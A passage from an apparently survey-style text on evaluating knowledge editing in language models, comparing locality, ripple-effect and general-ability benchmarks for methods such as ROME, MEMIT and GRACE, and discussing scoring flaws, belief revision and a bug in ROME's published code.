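Yao and colleagues report 1.0% locality for fine-tuning on CounterFact, while Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report 0.79 for the same model and questions. These results don't contradict each other, because the methods differ. Yao and colleagues removed the limit on how far the weights could move, and they define locality by whether answers stay unchanged rather than by whether the old answer still scores higher than the new one.

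Yao and colleagues conclude from the column on other facts that the methods change only the intended attribute. This conclusion is generous, since ROME still failed on one question in five. The test also picks the other attribute at random, so some questions are easy, such as the gender of a named person. ROME did far worse on same-subject facts in the synthetic networks of the previous section, so specifying "other facts about the same subject" is not enough to determine the score.

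Most of these edits plant falsehoods, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested real corrections in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* They turned facts from Wikidata, an online database, into questions and kept the ones a model got wrong. Their benchmark, HalluEditBench, has about 2,000 such mistakes for each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To score locality, they asked another question about the same subject and counted the answers that the edit left unchanged. For example, if the edit corrects the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, the test might ask who the company's CEO is.

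The scores were much lower than the standard tests had suggested. On Llama 3 and Mistral, five of the seven methods kept fewer than 40% of the answers. Those five included ROME, MEMIT and GRACE, which stores edits in a separate lookup table. The two exceptions were in-context editing, with about 60% on Llama 3, and a fine-tuning variant called FT-M, with about 80% on Mistral. Given the shared key described in the previous section, we would expect low scores for ROME and MEMIT, since every question is about the edited subject.

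The order of the methods also depended on the model. From worst to best, the rankings were:

- Llama 2: GRACE, MEMIT, ROME, FT-L, in-context editing, LoRA, FT-M
- Mistral: FT-L, LoRA, MEMIT, ROME, GRACE, in-context editing, FT-M

FT-L is another restricted form of fine-tuning, and LoRA trains small matrices that add to the existing weights. LoRA went from second best to second worst, and nine of the 21 pairs of methods swapped order. A locality score measured on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same method and the same kind of edit. Subject matter also had a large effect. In-context editing on Llama 3 kept nearly 80% of answers about places but only about 50% of those about art.

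Huang and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between locality and efficacy (also called reliability). GRACE corrected the most mistakes and had the worst locality on Llama 2, while FT-M had good locality and fairly low efficacy. A comparison of only seven methods could easily miss a moderate correlation. But the result still rules out treating a high success rate as a sign that an edit has no side effects, or assuming that every successful method must cause them.

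### Supplying the answer while testing it

A model's answer usually has several tokens, and a tester can test them in two ways. In free generation, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, as it does for a user. Under *teacher forcing*, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step and checks only whether the model predicts the next one.

Teacher forcing can give partial credit for an entirely wrong answer. For example, an edited model might answer "Renzo Piano" to a question about the Louvre's pyramid when the expected answer is "Ieoh Ming Pei". Under teacher forcing, the model gets the first token wrong. The tester then supplies "Ieoh", and the model predicts "Ming". The tester supplies "Ieoh Ming", and the model predicts "Pei". If each word is one token, the model scores two out of three. Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, so the tester doesn't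 see what the model would have written next.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on three models to measure how much this matters for edit success. Under the usual scoring, about 96% of single edits succeeded. When they scored answers roughly as in a standard question-answering test, success fell to 44% on zsRE and 39% on QAEdit, a question set they drew from real question-answering tests.

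They then changed the scoring one part at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B. The figures below are for ROME.

| Scoring | Share of edits that succeed |
|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 0.985 |
| Add task instructions to the question | 0.930 |
| Let the model generate freely, up to the expected length | 0.851 |
| Have another language model judge the whole answer | 0.783 |
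| Let the model decide when to stop | 0.556 |

The paper's abstract emphasizes teacher forcing, but the stopping rule accounts for almost three times as much of ROME's drop in success. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going, repeating it, drifting to another topic or contradicting themselves, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". GRACE's success collapsed earlier, falling from 0.998 to 0.412 when instructions were added and then to 0.036 with free generation.

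For single edits, Yang and colleagues are much less alarmed about locality than about whether the edit worked. They describe the side effects as minor and the locality scores as consistently favourable. A gap between the scoring methods appears after 1,000 sequential edits. On Llama 2, FT-M's locality was 0.42 under the usual scoring and 0.07 under the realistic one, and on Mistral it was 0.57 and 0.20. ROME's locality was close to zero under both methods.

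GRACE had a perfect locality score of 1.000 on all three models under both kinds of scoring, but in HalluEditBench it left fewer than 40% of answers unchanged on Llama 3 and Mistral. The most likely reason is that the first study used questions unrelated to the edits, while HalluEditBench used questions about the edited subject. An unrelated question, such as one about a London clock tower, should not trigger GRACE's lookup table. The two studies may also have used different settings for GRACE.

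Some researchers have since adopted the stricter procedure. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure and notes that methods often do well under teacher forcing and much worse without it. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) separately objects that the tests behind success scores contain no negative examples. An edited model that writes "Rome" after any mention of the Louvre would pass the usual tests, even though it would also complete "The Louvre is not in the city of" with "Rome". The paper finds that even leading methods often owe their scores to such shortcuts.

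### Short answers and long ones

Testing a model on short, freely generated answers still reveals little about how an edit affects a page of text. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write passages. For each edit, they used one prompt about the edited subject (such as the Eiffel Tower) and one about something closely linked to it (such as the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands). The prompts listed properties that the passage had to cover.

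A classifier, trained mostly on ratings by GPT-4, then scored the passages from 1 to 7 on several questions. *Edit consistency* asks whether the passage reflects the edit, and *factual consistency* asks whether it still agrees with facts that were true before. Only the second is close to locality. These are the scores for Llama 2 7B chat:

| Method | Edit consistency, subject | Factual consistency, subject | Factual consistency, linked topic |
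|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

ROME and MEMIT made the edit most visible, and their passages also contradicted more of the old facts, which Rosati and colleagues call "factual drift". After an edit moved the actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland, the passage about her teacher described him as Polish too. An edit that moved a band to Sydney also changed its members and its style of music. Another passage described the writer Paul Guimard as a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s.

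Short tests did not predict this drift. The correlations between factual consistency and the usual short scores ranged from −0.08 to 0.05. The correlations for edit success were slightly higher, from 0.10 to 0.17.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these near-zero values. First, the human raters used to check the classifier agreed poorly (0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement), and noisy ratings pull correlations towards zero. Second, factual consistency mixes side effects with ripple effects. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a good passage should contradict the old statement that it is in France, but it would lose points for doing so. Rosati and colleagues accept that some drift may be desirable. The examples are harder to dismiss, because a band's move to Sydney does not imply a new line-up.

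### Can the scores tell methods apart?

Even when a test's questions are suitable, its score may be too coarse to show which of two methods preserves more of the model's original behaviour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue that the common scores have this defect. They point out that papers often compare the edited model's output with an annotated answer, regardless of what the unedited model would have output. On zsRE the usual measure is *token match*, the share of the annotated answer's tokens that the edited model predicts under teacher forcing.

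They tested unedited Llama 3 8B on 2,000 zsRE locality questions, with another language model as judge. Llama's answer agreed with the annotation on only 33% of them. Token match was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest. Since the score is nearly the same whether or not the model gives the annotated answer, an edit that destroys that answer may barely change it. Part of the reason, as in the pyramid example, is that later tokens are easy to guess from earlier ones.

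They propose to ignore the annotations and compare the two models directly at the last token of the question, where the answer begins. One measure is the KL divergence. The other is the overlap between the k most probable tokens before the edit, T, and after it, T′:

|T ∩ T′| / k

With k = 10, a model that keeps seven of its ten most probable next tokens scores 0.7. With k = 1, the measure is the unchanged-answer score for the first token, so part of the remedy is to return to the definition of locality the field already had.

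To compare the measures, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits at once with MEMIT and varied λ, which sets how strongly old knowledge is protected, by a factor of 10,000. On CounterFact with Llama 3, the old-versus-new score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while the share of prompts with an unchanged top token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%.

The next table compares several methods on the same model, again after 2,000 edits at once. PMET is related to MEMIT, RLEdit is a learned editor, and WISE stores its edits in an added memory. All values are percentages.

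| Method | CounterFact: old versus new | CounterFact: same top token | zsRE: token match | zsRE: same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 | 38.6 | 100 |
| WISE | 83.4 | 97.7 | 39.3 | 53.1 |
| MEMIT | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 87.2 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| PMET | 83.9 | 61.2 | 47.8 | 13.1 |
| RLEdit | 49.2 | 2.6 | 36.7 | 1.7 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit are about equal by the old scores, with AlphaEdit slightly ahead on zsRE. AlphaEdit changes clearly more by the new scores, which fits the finding in *BetaEdit* that it often disturbs protected values more than MEMIT. PMET's result is even stranger, because its token match on zsRE is well above the unedited model's although it changed the top token on 87% of the questions. WISE's good result on CounterFact means little because only 18% of its edits there succeeded.

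PMET's row also shows a weakness in the new measures. After the edits, the model gave exactly the annotated answer on 9.9% of questions, up from 0.2%. The edits were all short questions with short answers, so they had probably taught the model to reply with a bare name instead of a sentence. That would change the top token on many questions without removing any knowledge. The change in style is still a side effect, but a score that counts it the same as a wrong answer will make some methods look worse than a user would find them.

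The paper's abstract overstates one part of its case when it says that the existing scores correlate weakly with the strength of the protection. That is true of token match, but CounterFact's old-versus-new score followed the strength closely on all three models tested, with rank correlations of 0.87, 0.97 and 1.00. The problem with that score on Llama 3 is that it barely changes, though on Qwen2.5 7B it changed by 17 points. The paper also reports that methods rank in much the same order on both datasets under the new scores but not under the existing ones. However, one of the two comparisons for the existing scores apparently compares old-versus-new on CounterFact with token match on zsRE, so some disagreement is expected.

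Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-2 XL are old and small by 2026 standards. Liu and colleagues chose them because newer models may have seen the test questions in training. The new measures also score only the first token of the answer, so they miss a passage that begins correctly and goes wrong a sentence later.

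## Which other facts should change along with the edited one?

If an edit makes a model place the Louvre in Rome, the model should also say that the museum is in Italy, but a change in the opening date it gives is a side effect. Comparing answers from before and after the edit doesn't distinguish the two kinds of change, so a tester also needs a list of what the edit implies.

Researchers usually take the list of facts that should change from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. The graph links the Louvre to Paris and Paris to France, so a tester can follow the links to find answers that depend on the edited one.

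### RippleEdits: six kinds of question

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits in this way, using facts up to two links away from the edited one. In their main example, the edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They test edits like this with six kinds of question.

- *Logical generalisation*: some relations obey rules. Siblinghood works in both directions, so Carminowe's sibling should now be Prince.
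- *Compositionality I*: the question passes through the edited fact to a fact about the new object. The professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's.
- *Compositionality II*: the question starts from something else and arrives at the edited subject. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the siblings of the label's founder should now include Carminowe.
- *Subject aliasing*: the edit should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".
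- *Preservation*: a person can have several siblings, so Tyka Nelson should still be one of them.
- *Relation specificity*: facts that don't depend on the edited one should stay the same. The paper's example is the name of Prince's mother.

The last example conflicts with the paper's own method. Cohen and colleagues generated questions using handwritten rules for 54 relations, and one rule gives siblings the same mother. By that rule, Prince's mother should change to Carminowe's, or Carminowe's to Prince's. Half-siblings exist, so neither the example nor the rule is right in every case. The team also checked 200 questions by hand, but only for sense and grammar, which would not reveal a wrong implication.

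The abstract gives the benchmark's size as 5,000 edits, but the data section describes 4,000. Of these, 2,000 are recent facts from Wikidata that an older model could not have learned. The other 2,000 are invented, half about randomly chosen subjects and half about popular ones. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions.

Cohen and colleagues tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT, with a simple baseline of in-context editing, in which the prompt introduced the new fact with "Imagine that". They scored only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model had given correctly before the edit. A low score therefore means the model failed to use or keep a fact it had. The table gives accuracy in per cent for LLaMA 7B.

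| Criterion | ROME: recent | ROME: random | ROME: popular | In-context: recent | In-context: random | In-context: popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 16.7 | 54.3 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 71.1 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 47.8 | 35.5 | 37.4 | 74.8 | 73.8 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | 50.0 | 49.5 | 16.2 | 85.0 | 80.3 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 93.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
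| Preservation | 97.6 | 17.8 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 59.3 | 38.9 | 20.6 | 77.9 | 69.6 | 78.0 |
| Average | 60.8 | 48.7 | 49.4 | 82.8 | 82.5 | 81.3 |

ROME's edits carried over well to other names for the subject, but much less well to facts that follow from the edit. They also changed facts that should have stayed the same. For popular subjects, the edited model kept only about a fifth of its other facts about the subject. The preservation scores are less reliable because the benchmark has only about one preservation question for every two edits.

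The in-context baseline had the best average in every case except recent facts on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, where ROME scored 71.4 and the baseline 69.9. The averages are not quite comparable, since each method is scored only on its own successful edits. The baseline also has the new fact in its prompt, so it can reason from it as from any other sentence there.

A missed ripple effect is often a side effect too, because the model has lost the old answer without gaining the new one. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA. The model wrote something like "unknown" in 45% of them, gave a different wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%, and repeated its old answer in 20.5%. With the in-context baseline, 71% of the failures were answers like "unknown". That may be a sensible reply to a question that begins "Imagine that", if the imagined fact doesn't determine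 the answer.

Edits to popular subjects were less likely to change the related facts that should have changed with them. On GPT-J, ROME's score for logical generalisation was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on a popular subject. They call the number of facts an edit should affect its *severity*. For example, moving Rome to France would change the Colosseum's country and the language people speak in the city, whereas giving Prince a new sibling would change much less.

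### MQuAKE: longer chains

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes questions that need up to four links, while RippleEdits stops at two. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. The benchmark has 9,218 chains with invented edits and 1,868 with real changes found by comparing copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023.

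The test used only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact. The unedited model still answered only 40.5% of the chained questions, which is the right baseline for an edited model. After edits with ROME, GPT-J could recall every fact in 84.6% of the chains but answered only 7.4% of the chained questions. With MEMIT, the figures were 91.3% and 7.0%. The scoring for chained questions is lenient, because the model needs to answer only one of three wordings correctly.

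Prompting the model to reason step by step raised ROME's score to 19.9%, compared with 39.5% for the unedited model. So part of the failure comes from having to combine the facts without writing them down. Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, stores the edits outside the model, splits the question into steps and checks each draft answer against the stored edits. It beat the weight-editing methods by a large margin.

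Another likely reason for the failures is that ROME ties its update to the subject's name. A question about the city of the museum that holds the *Mona Lisa* never mentions the Louvre, so the edit can help only if the model identifies the museum early enough for the edited layer to use it. Questions that name the edited subject should therefore be easier, but the RippleEdits results are mixed. For popular subjects on LLaMA, ROME did much better on Compositionality I, which names the subject, than on Compositionality II, but this was not true for recent or random subjects. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates the two cases, with 240 questions in which the edited fact is the first step and 359 in which it is the second.

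A correct final answer can also come from faulty reasoning. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore counts a chained answer as correct only if every intermediate answer is correct. This check requires a model that writes out its steps.

A longer chain also requires more assumptions about what stays fixed. In one MQuAKE example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The benchmark's correct answer to where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered is then "Beijing". That is right if Watt still works for the University of Glasgow, as he did in the eighteenth century. But if he had made a film in 2008, he might have had a different employer.

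### UniEdit: one rule for both kinds of test

In *UNIEDIT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 311,142 test entries from Wikidata in 25 fields, from astronomy to law. Each entry has an edit, a generalisation question whose answer should change, and a locality question whose answer should stay the same. They use a single procedure to produce both kinds of question.

1. Pick a subject from the field and one of its facts at random. This fact is the edit.
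2. For the generalisation question, start with the whole edited fact and add neighbouring facts at either end, up to a chain of four.
3. For the locality question, start with a different fact and extend it in the same way. The starting fact may share the edit's subject, relation or object, or nothing at all, but the chain must not contain the edited fact itself.
4. Choose one item in the chain as the answer, and drop any extension that would make the question ambiguous. If the answer lies in the middle, two chains lead to it, and the question becomes whether both lead to the same thing.
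5. Have a language model, DeepSeek-V3, turn the chain into a sentence.

UniEdit's generalisation questions therefore include ripple effects as well as rewordings. The table shows the percentage results for single edits to Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| In-context editing | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |
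| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| Transformer-Patcher | 73.0 | 49.8 | 83.3 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |

On Llama, ROME and GRACE did no better on the generalisation questions than the unedited model, even though GRACE had near-perfect reliability and locality. ROME did improve on the unedited model by 8 points on GPT-2 XL and 12 on GPT-J. In-context editing and SERAC generalised best but were weaker on locality. Both had an advantage because they used examples from UniEdit's training set.

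The scoring is lenient. For most questions, a token of the correct answer counts if it is among the model's five most probable tokens. The answer to every question about whether two chains lead to the same thing is "Yes", so a model that had only become more likely to output "Yes" would gain points.

Adding more facts to a chain generally lowered generalisation scores but not locality scores, which sometimes improved. Chen and colleagues think this is because a complex question has less in common with the edit and so is less likely to trigger it. If so, a tester could raise a method's locality score just by asking more complex questions.

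The procedure can miss questions whose answers should change, because it counts a question as affected only if its chain contains the whole edited fact. For example, a graph may store the Louvre's city and its country as two separate facts. If an edit changes the city, a question built from the country fact alone would be classed as a locality question, although its answer depends on the city.

This is less of a problem in UniEdit than it would be in a test with invented edits, because UniEdit's edits are facts from Wikidata and are already consistent with the rest of the graph. It is still a problem when a model's mistakes are consistent with each other. Suppose a model wrongly places a museum in Rome and its country as Italy, and an edit corrects the city to Paris. The locality test compares the model's new answer about the country with its old one, so the model loses a point for correctly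 changing the country to France.

### Why some edits have no agreed consequences

Better rules would fix the country question, but Hase and colleagues argue that for many edits no rule could supply the right answers. The underlying problem, which philosophers call belief revision, is how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. In the classical theory, the agent keeps its beliefs consistent and gives up those that explain and inform the least, but philosophers have not agreed on a general standard for identifying them.

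The principle works well in easy cases. For example, "the Louvre is in Rome", "Rome is in Italy" and "the Louvre is in France" cannot all be true. Someone who accepts the edit that puts the Louvre in Rome could restore consistency by moving Rome to France, but that would change far more facts than moving one museum to Italy.

It is harder to say what should change when an edit gives Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau the same nationality without specifying which one. Like the Louvre edit, it leaves several possibilities open, so there is no correct probability for "American" after "Obama's nationality is". Hase and colleagues point out that many simple edits have this problem, because denying a true fact rarely determines what is true instead.

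The right response also depends on what the agent already believes. Two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they start from different assumptions. Two models may differ in the same way, so scoring both against a single list of correct answers may be unfair to one of them. As of 2024, Hase and colleagues knew of no work on editing that accounted for a model's background beliefs.

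Extreme edits are the hardest to score because nobody can list which other facts should change with them. A developer who wants to know whether any belief can be changed should try some of the most deeply rooted ones, for example by making the model say that the moon is made of cheese. It is then unclear whether the model should also say that the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

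A model may not have a single set of beliefs to revise. It learned from text by many authors who disagreed, and an edit doesn't specify whose view should change. If the edited model contradicts itself, the cause could be the editing method, a general lack of consistency in the model, or its imitation of different authors in different contexts. Testing the unedited model for contradictions would at least show which ones were there before the edit.

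This argument is strongest for an edit's borderline consequences. Most practical edits also have some consequences that nobody would dispute, such as that a museum in Rome is in Italy. But the argument rules out a complete list of the facts that should change, and therefore a complete count of side effects.

### Comparing an edited model with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues created a small world in which they could calculate the correct test answers. They used people, places and other items from Wikidata but decided for themselves which facts depend on which. In this world, where someone studied affects their occupation, and where they were born affects their citizenship. They generated 204 million tokens of text about this world and used it to train a model with 83 million weights, which memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

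They then gave the same text to a Bayesian model, which serves as the ideal reasoner. It estimates where a person studied by counting how often each school appears with that person's name, after adding one to every count. For the occupation, it averages over the possible schools:

p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) · p(school | person), summed over all schools

An edit counts as extra observations, either 1,000 or just enough to make the new fact at least 95% probable. Suppose that after an edit the reasoner gives a probability of 0.95 that a person went to a school of architecture and 0.05 that they went to a film school. If 80% of people from the first school and 10% from the second are architects, the probability that this person is an architect is 0.95 · 0.8 + 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.765.

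Hase and colleagues edited the model with a rank-one form of LoRA fine-tuning. The table shows how often the model's answer agreed with the ideal reasoner's for edits that should also change a dependent fact, such as the occupation.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The edited relation, another subject | 91% | 90% |
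| The dependent relation, another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edits almost never changed the dependent fact as they should have, even though this editor is nearly perfect by the usual measures, since every edit succeeded and other subjects were almost unaffected. For example, after an edit gave Grace Stone Coates a new university, her most probable occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not.

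A reader might side with the edited model here, because if many documents call someone a Hollywood producer, learning that she attended a different university is a poor reason to doubt them. The ideal reasoner gives a different answer because, in the generated text, a person's occupation is drawn again from the school's distribution each time it comes up, and the formula gives no direct weight to statements about that person's own occupation. Its answers are correct for this generated world, but only because Hase and colleagues had already decided which facts depend on which.

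The model also broke basic rules of probability before any edit, so its failure to keep related statements consistent is weak evidence about editing. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. They used one editing method and one small model, so the 1% is not an estimate for the large models in use today.

### Can the world supply the answers?

One reply is that these puzzles come from testing with invented facts. When an edit records a real event, the tester can look up what else changed. Hase and colleagues themselves suggest using events that happened after a model's training data ends. The real changes in MQuAKE and the recent facts in RippleEdits are tests of this kind.

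This solves much of the problem. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the prime minister, the correct answer for the prime minister's spouse is on record, because he did hold the office. When an edit corrects an old mistake, the surrounding facts are also already known. This approach also avoids the strange combinations that random edits produce, such as James Watt and *WALL-E*.

A tester who compares the edited model with the current state of the world can mistake other outdated facts for failures of the edit. For example, a new prime minister usually appoints a new cabinet, so after an edit that changes only the prime minister's name, the model's old answer about the foreign secretary may be false. The model can't work out the new foreign secretary from the edit, so this is a second outdated fact that needs its own edit.

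Using a real fact for the edit doesn't make the implied facts easy for a model to update either. On the recent facts in RippleEdits, ROME scored 16.7% for logical generalisation on LLaMA, lower than on either set of invented edits. Hase and colleagues also doubt that new events are representative of the older misunderstandings developers may want to correct.

### What happens to the score when the boundary is wrong

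Suppose two edited models both give Rome as the Louvre's location and still name the right architect for its pyramid. For the museum's country, Model A gives Italy and Model B gives France. Three testers all check that the architect's name has not changed, but they treat the country differently.

| What the test does with the country | Model A (Italy) | Model B (France) |
|---|---|---|
| Requires the old answer | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
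| Leaves it out | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Requires the implied answer | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The test that requires the country to stay the same scores the correctly edited model below the one that contradicts itself. A test that leaves the country out can't distinguish them. The standard locality sets also omit such implications, since CounterFact covers neighbouring subjects and zsRE covers unrelated ones. Only the third test ranks the models correctly, but someone has to work out the implication beforehand. Where people disagree about an implication, as with the French kings, a tester can report how the answer changed without marking it right or wrong.

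Recent evidence suggests that contradictions like Model B's are common. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how updates spread in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights. They compared editing, mainly using AlphaEdit, to unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge. They used GPT-4o to build knowledge graphs in biology, economics, history and physics, with broad concepts at the root and specific cases at the leaves.

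They found that edits tended to change related answers that should have stayed the same, while unlearning often failed to reach related facts. They used GPT-4o to classify the failures in open-ended answers. Unwanted spreading appeared in 35% of the failures after editing and 15% after unlearning, and contradictions between the updated fact and related knowledge appeared in 30% and 12%. The editing shares across all failure types add up to more than 100%, so the categories must overlap.

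The paper is less reliable on where edits spread most. Its introduction says the problem is worst for broad concepts, but its results section says it is worst at the lower levels. It also describes near-perfect accuracy for edits to leaf facts. However, the accuracies it plots for the three levels are about 20% to 24% on four-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%.

Luo and colleagues also use position in the graph to decide which facts an edit should affect. They expect a change to a root concept to affect everything below it and a change to a leaf to stay local. But a fact can be below another without depending on it. One of their example facts is that scientists discovered the DNA double helix in 1953. Changing the year to 1955 should not change the answer to the question about its role in medicine, even though that question is on the same branch.

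## Do edits damage general abilities, and does the damage add up?

An edited model may get worse at arithmetic or at writing coherent sentences even if it answers every question about the Louvre and its neighbours correctly. Researchers look for such losses with benchmarks of *general abilities*, such as reasoning, reading comprehension and answering exam questions. With the editing methods of 2020 to 2023, a few dozen to about a thousand edits often ruined a model, and a single ROME edit occasionally did. Some newer methods can make thousands of edits without ruining the model, but the tests behind that result are narrow.

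### Three editing protocols

Studies apply edits in three ways:

- *Single editing*: apply one edit, test the model, restore the original weights and move on to the next edit. The score is an average over many models with one edit each.
- *Batch editing*: apply many edits in one update.
- *Sequential editing*: apply edits one after another without restoring the weights. If E is the editing method and Sₜ the edit at step t, the model after that step is Mₜ = E(Mₜ₋₁, Sₜ). Each step can itself be a batch.

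Results from one protocol don't carry over to another. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-J with the same 5,000 CounterFact facts separately and in sequence, using both the published ROME code and a corrected version. Edit success here is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one.

| Version of ROME | Edit success: separate | Edit success: in sequence | Old-versus-new: separate | Old-versus-new: in sequence |
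|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published code | 99.9% | 62.4% | 75.8% | 52.1% |
| Corrected code | 99.7% | 97.9% | 80.6% | 59.5% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the old-versus-new test, and unedited GPT-J scored 83% in tests by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues. So even the corrected version, which looks harmless when each edit is tested alone, lost most of its locality over the sequence of edits.

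One reason is that small side effects add up. Each edit can slightly shift the value for an unrelated key, and after t edits the value has moved by the sum of those shifts. Suppose each shift is 2% as long as an intended change, so a test after one edit would measure only that 2%. After 100 edits, the total shift is twice the length of an intended change if all the shifts point the same way. If they point in unrelated directions, the total grows with the square root of t and reaches 20% of that length.

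Another reason is that a rare disastrous edit hardly affects an average over thousands of separately edited models, but in a sequence every later edit starts from the broken model.

Good batch results can also mislead, because they may not hold when edits are made in sequence. MEMIT solves for all the facts in a batch together, which accounts for interactions between those edits. In a sequence, its protective term C₀ still describes only the original sample of text, so a later edit can disturb an earlier one. In the locality tests by Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2,000 MEMIT edits in one batch left the top token unchanged on 77% of CounterFact's neighbouring prompts in Llama 3 8B. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3.1 8B in batches of 100, and only 0.6% of such answers stayed the same. The two studies used slightly different models and probably different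 settings, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### One edit that breaks a model

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to add to GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The edited model produced meaningless text and did little better than guessing on three standard tasks.

To find out how common this was, they tried four editing methods on three models with two question sets, restoring the original weights after every edit. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences exceeded 1,000. Only ROME on CounterFact caused any collapses. Of the 21,919 facts, 77 caused GPT-2 XL to collapse, 85 GPT-J and 21 Llama 2 7B. The table shows the worst case for each model. PIQA is the two-choice physics test, so guessing gives 50%. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of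 a passage.

| Model | Perplexity: before | Perplexity: after | PIQA: before | PIQA: after | LAMBADA: before | LAMBADA: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 | 179,838 | 70.8% | 52.7% | 44.6% | 0% |
| GPT-J | 50 | 184,391 | 75.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 37 | 7,751 | 78.5% | 50.9% | 68.1% | 0.1% |

Locality scores can miss such a collapse. After one edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score, but its perplexity was 6,275 and its PIQA score was near chance. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, gave a locality score of 0 even though perplexity and the PIQA score were normal.

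Yang and colleagues propose perplexity as a quick warning of damage, because running a set of benchmarks after every edit takes too long. To test this, they made 23 edited versions of each model, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000, and ran benchmarks on all of them. Higher perplexity went with lower scores on every task. They recommend it only for detecting drastic changes, and it can miss a large loss on a single task. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits in sequence, Llama 2's perplexity had risen from 37 to 100, far below the threshold of 1,000, but its score on Natural Questions had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%. They nevertheless count this as a case where MEMIT preserved the model's capabilities.

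The 107 facts that broke at least one model form a set called HardCF. For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subjects were mostly single common words at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". For Llama 2, they were names ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr."

Applying the HardCF edits one after another made the model collapse within 60 steps for nearly every combination of method and model. GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT did not collapse, but only 23 of the 107 edits worked. Constrained fine-tuning and MEND also failed on ordinary facts, while ROME and MEMIT caused collapse only on the hard ones.

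Yang and colleagues then built a larger set, HardEdit. They used GPT-3.5 to generate 1,392 false statements about well-known one-word subjects and kept the 469 that each broke GPT-2 XL in a single ROME edit. HardEdit is therefore a strict test of ROME's particular weakness, which turned out to have a specific cause.

### The fault in ROME's code

ROME's derivation uses one key for the subject throughout, averaged over many random openings. Gupta and colleagues found that the published code mixes this averaged key, k*, with the key from the bare prompt, k₀:

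Δ = (v* − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

When the same key is used throughout, the denominator is k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, which is always positive, but with two different keys it can be close to zero, which makes the update very large. In the earlier two-dimensional example, k* = (1, 0), C⁻¹k* = (4/3, −2/3) and the correct denominator is 1.33. If the bare key is (0.45, 0.85), the denominator becomes 4/3 · 0.45 − 2/3 · 0.85 = 0.033, which makes the update about 40 times larger.

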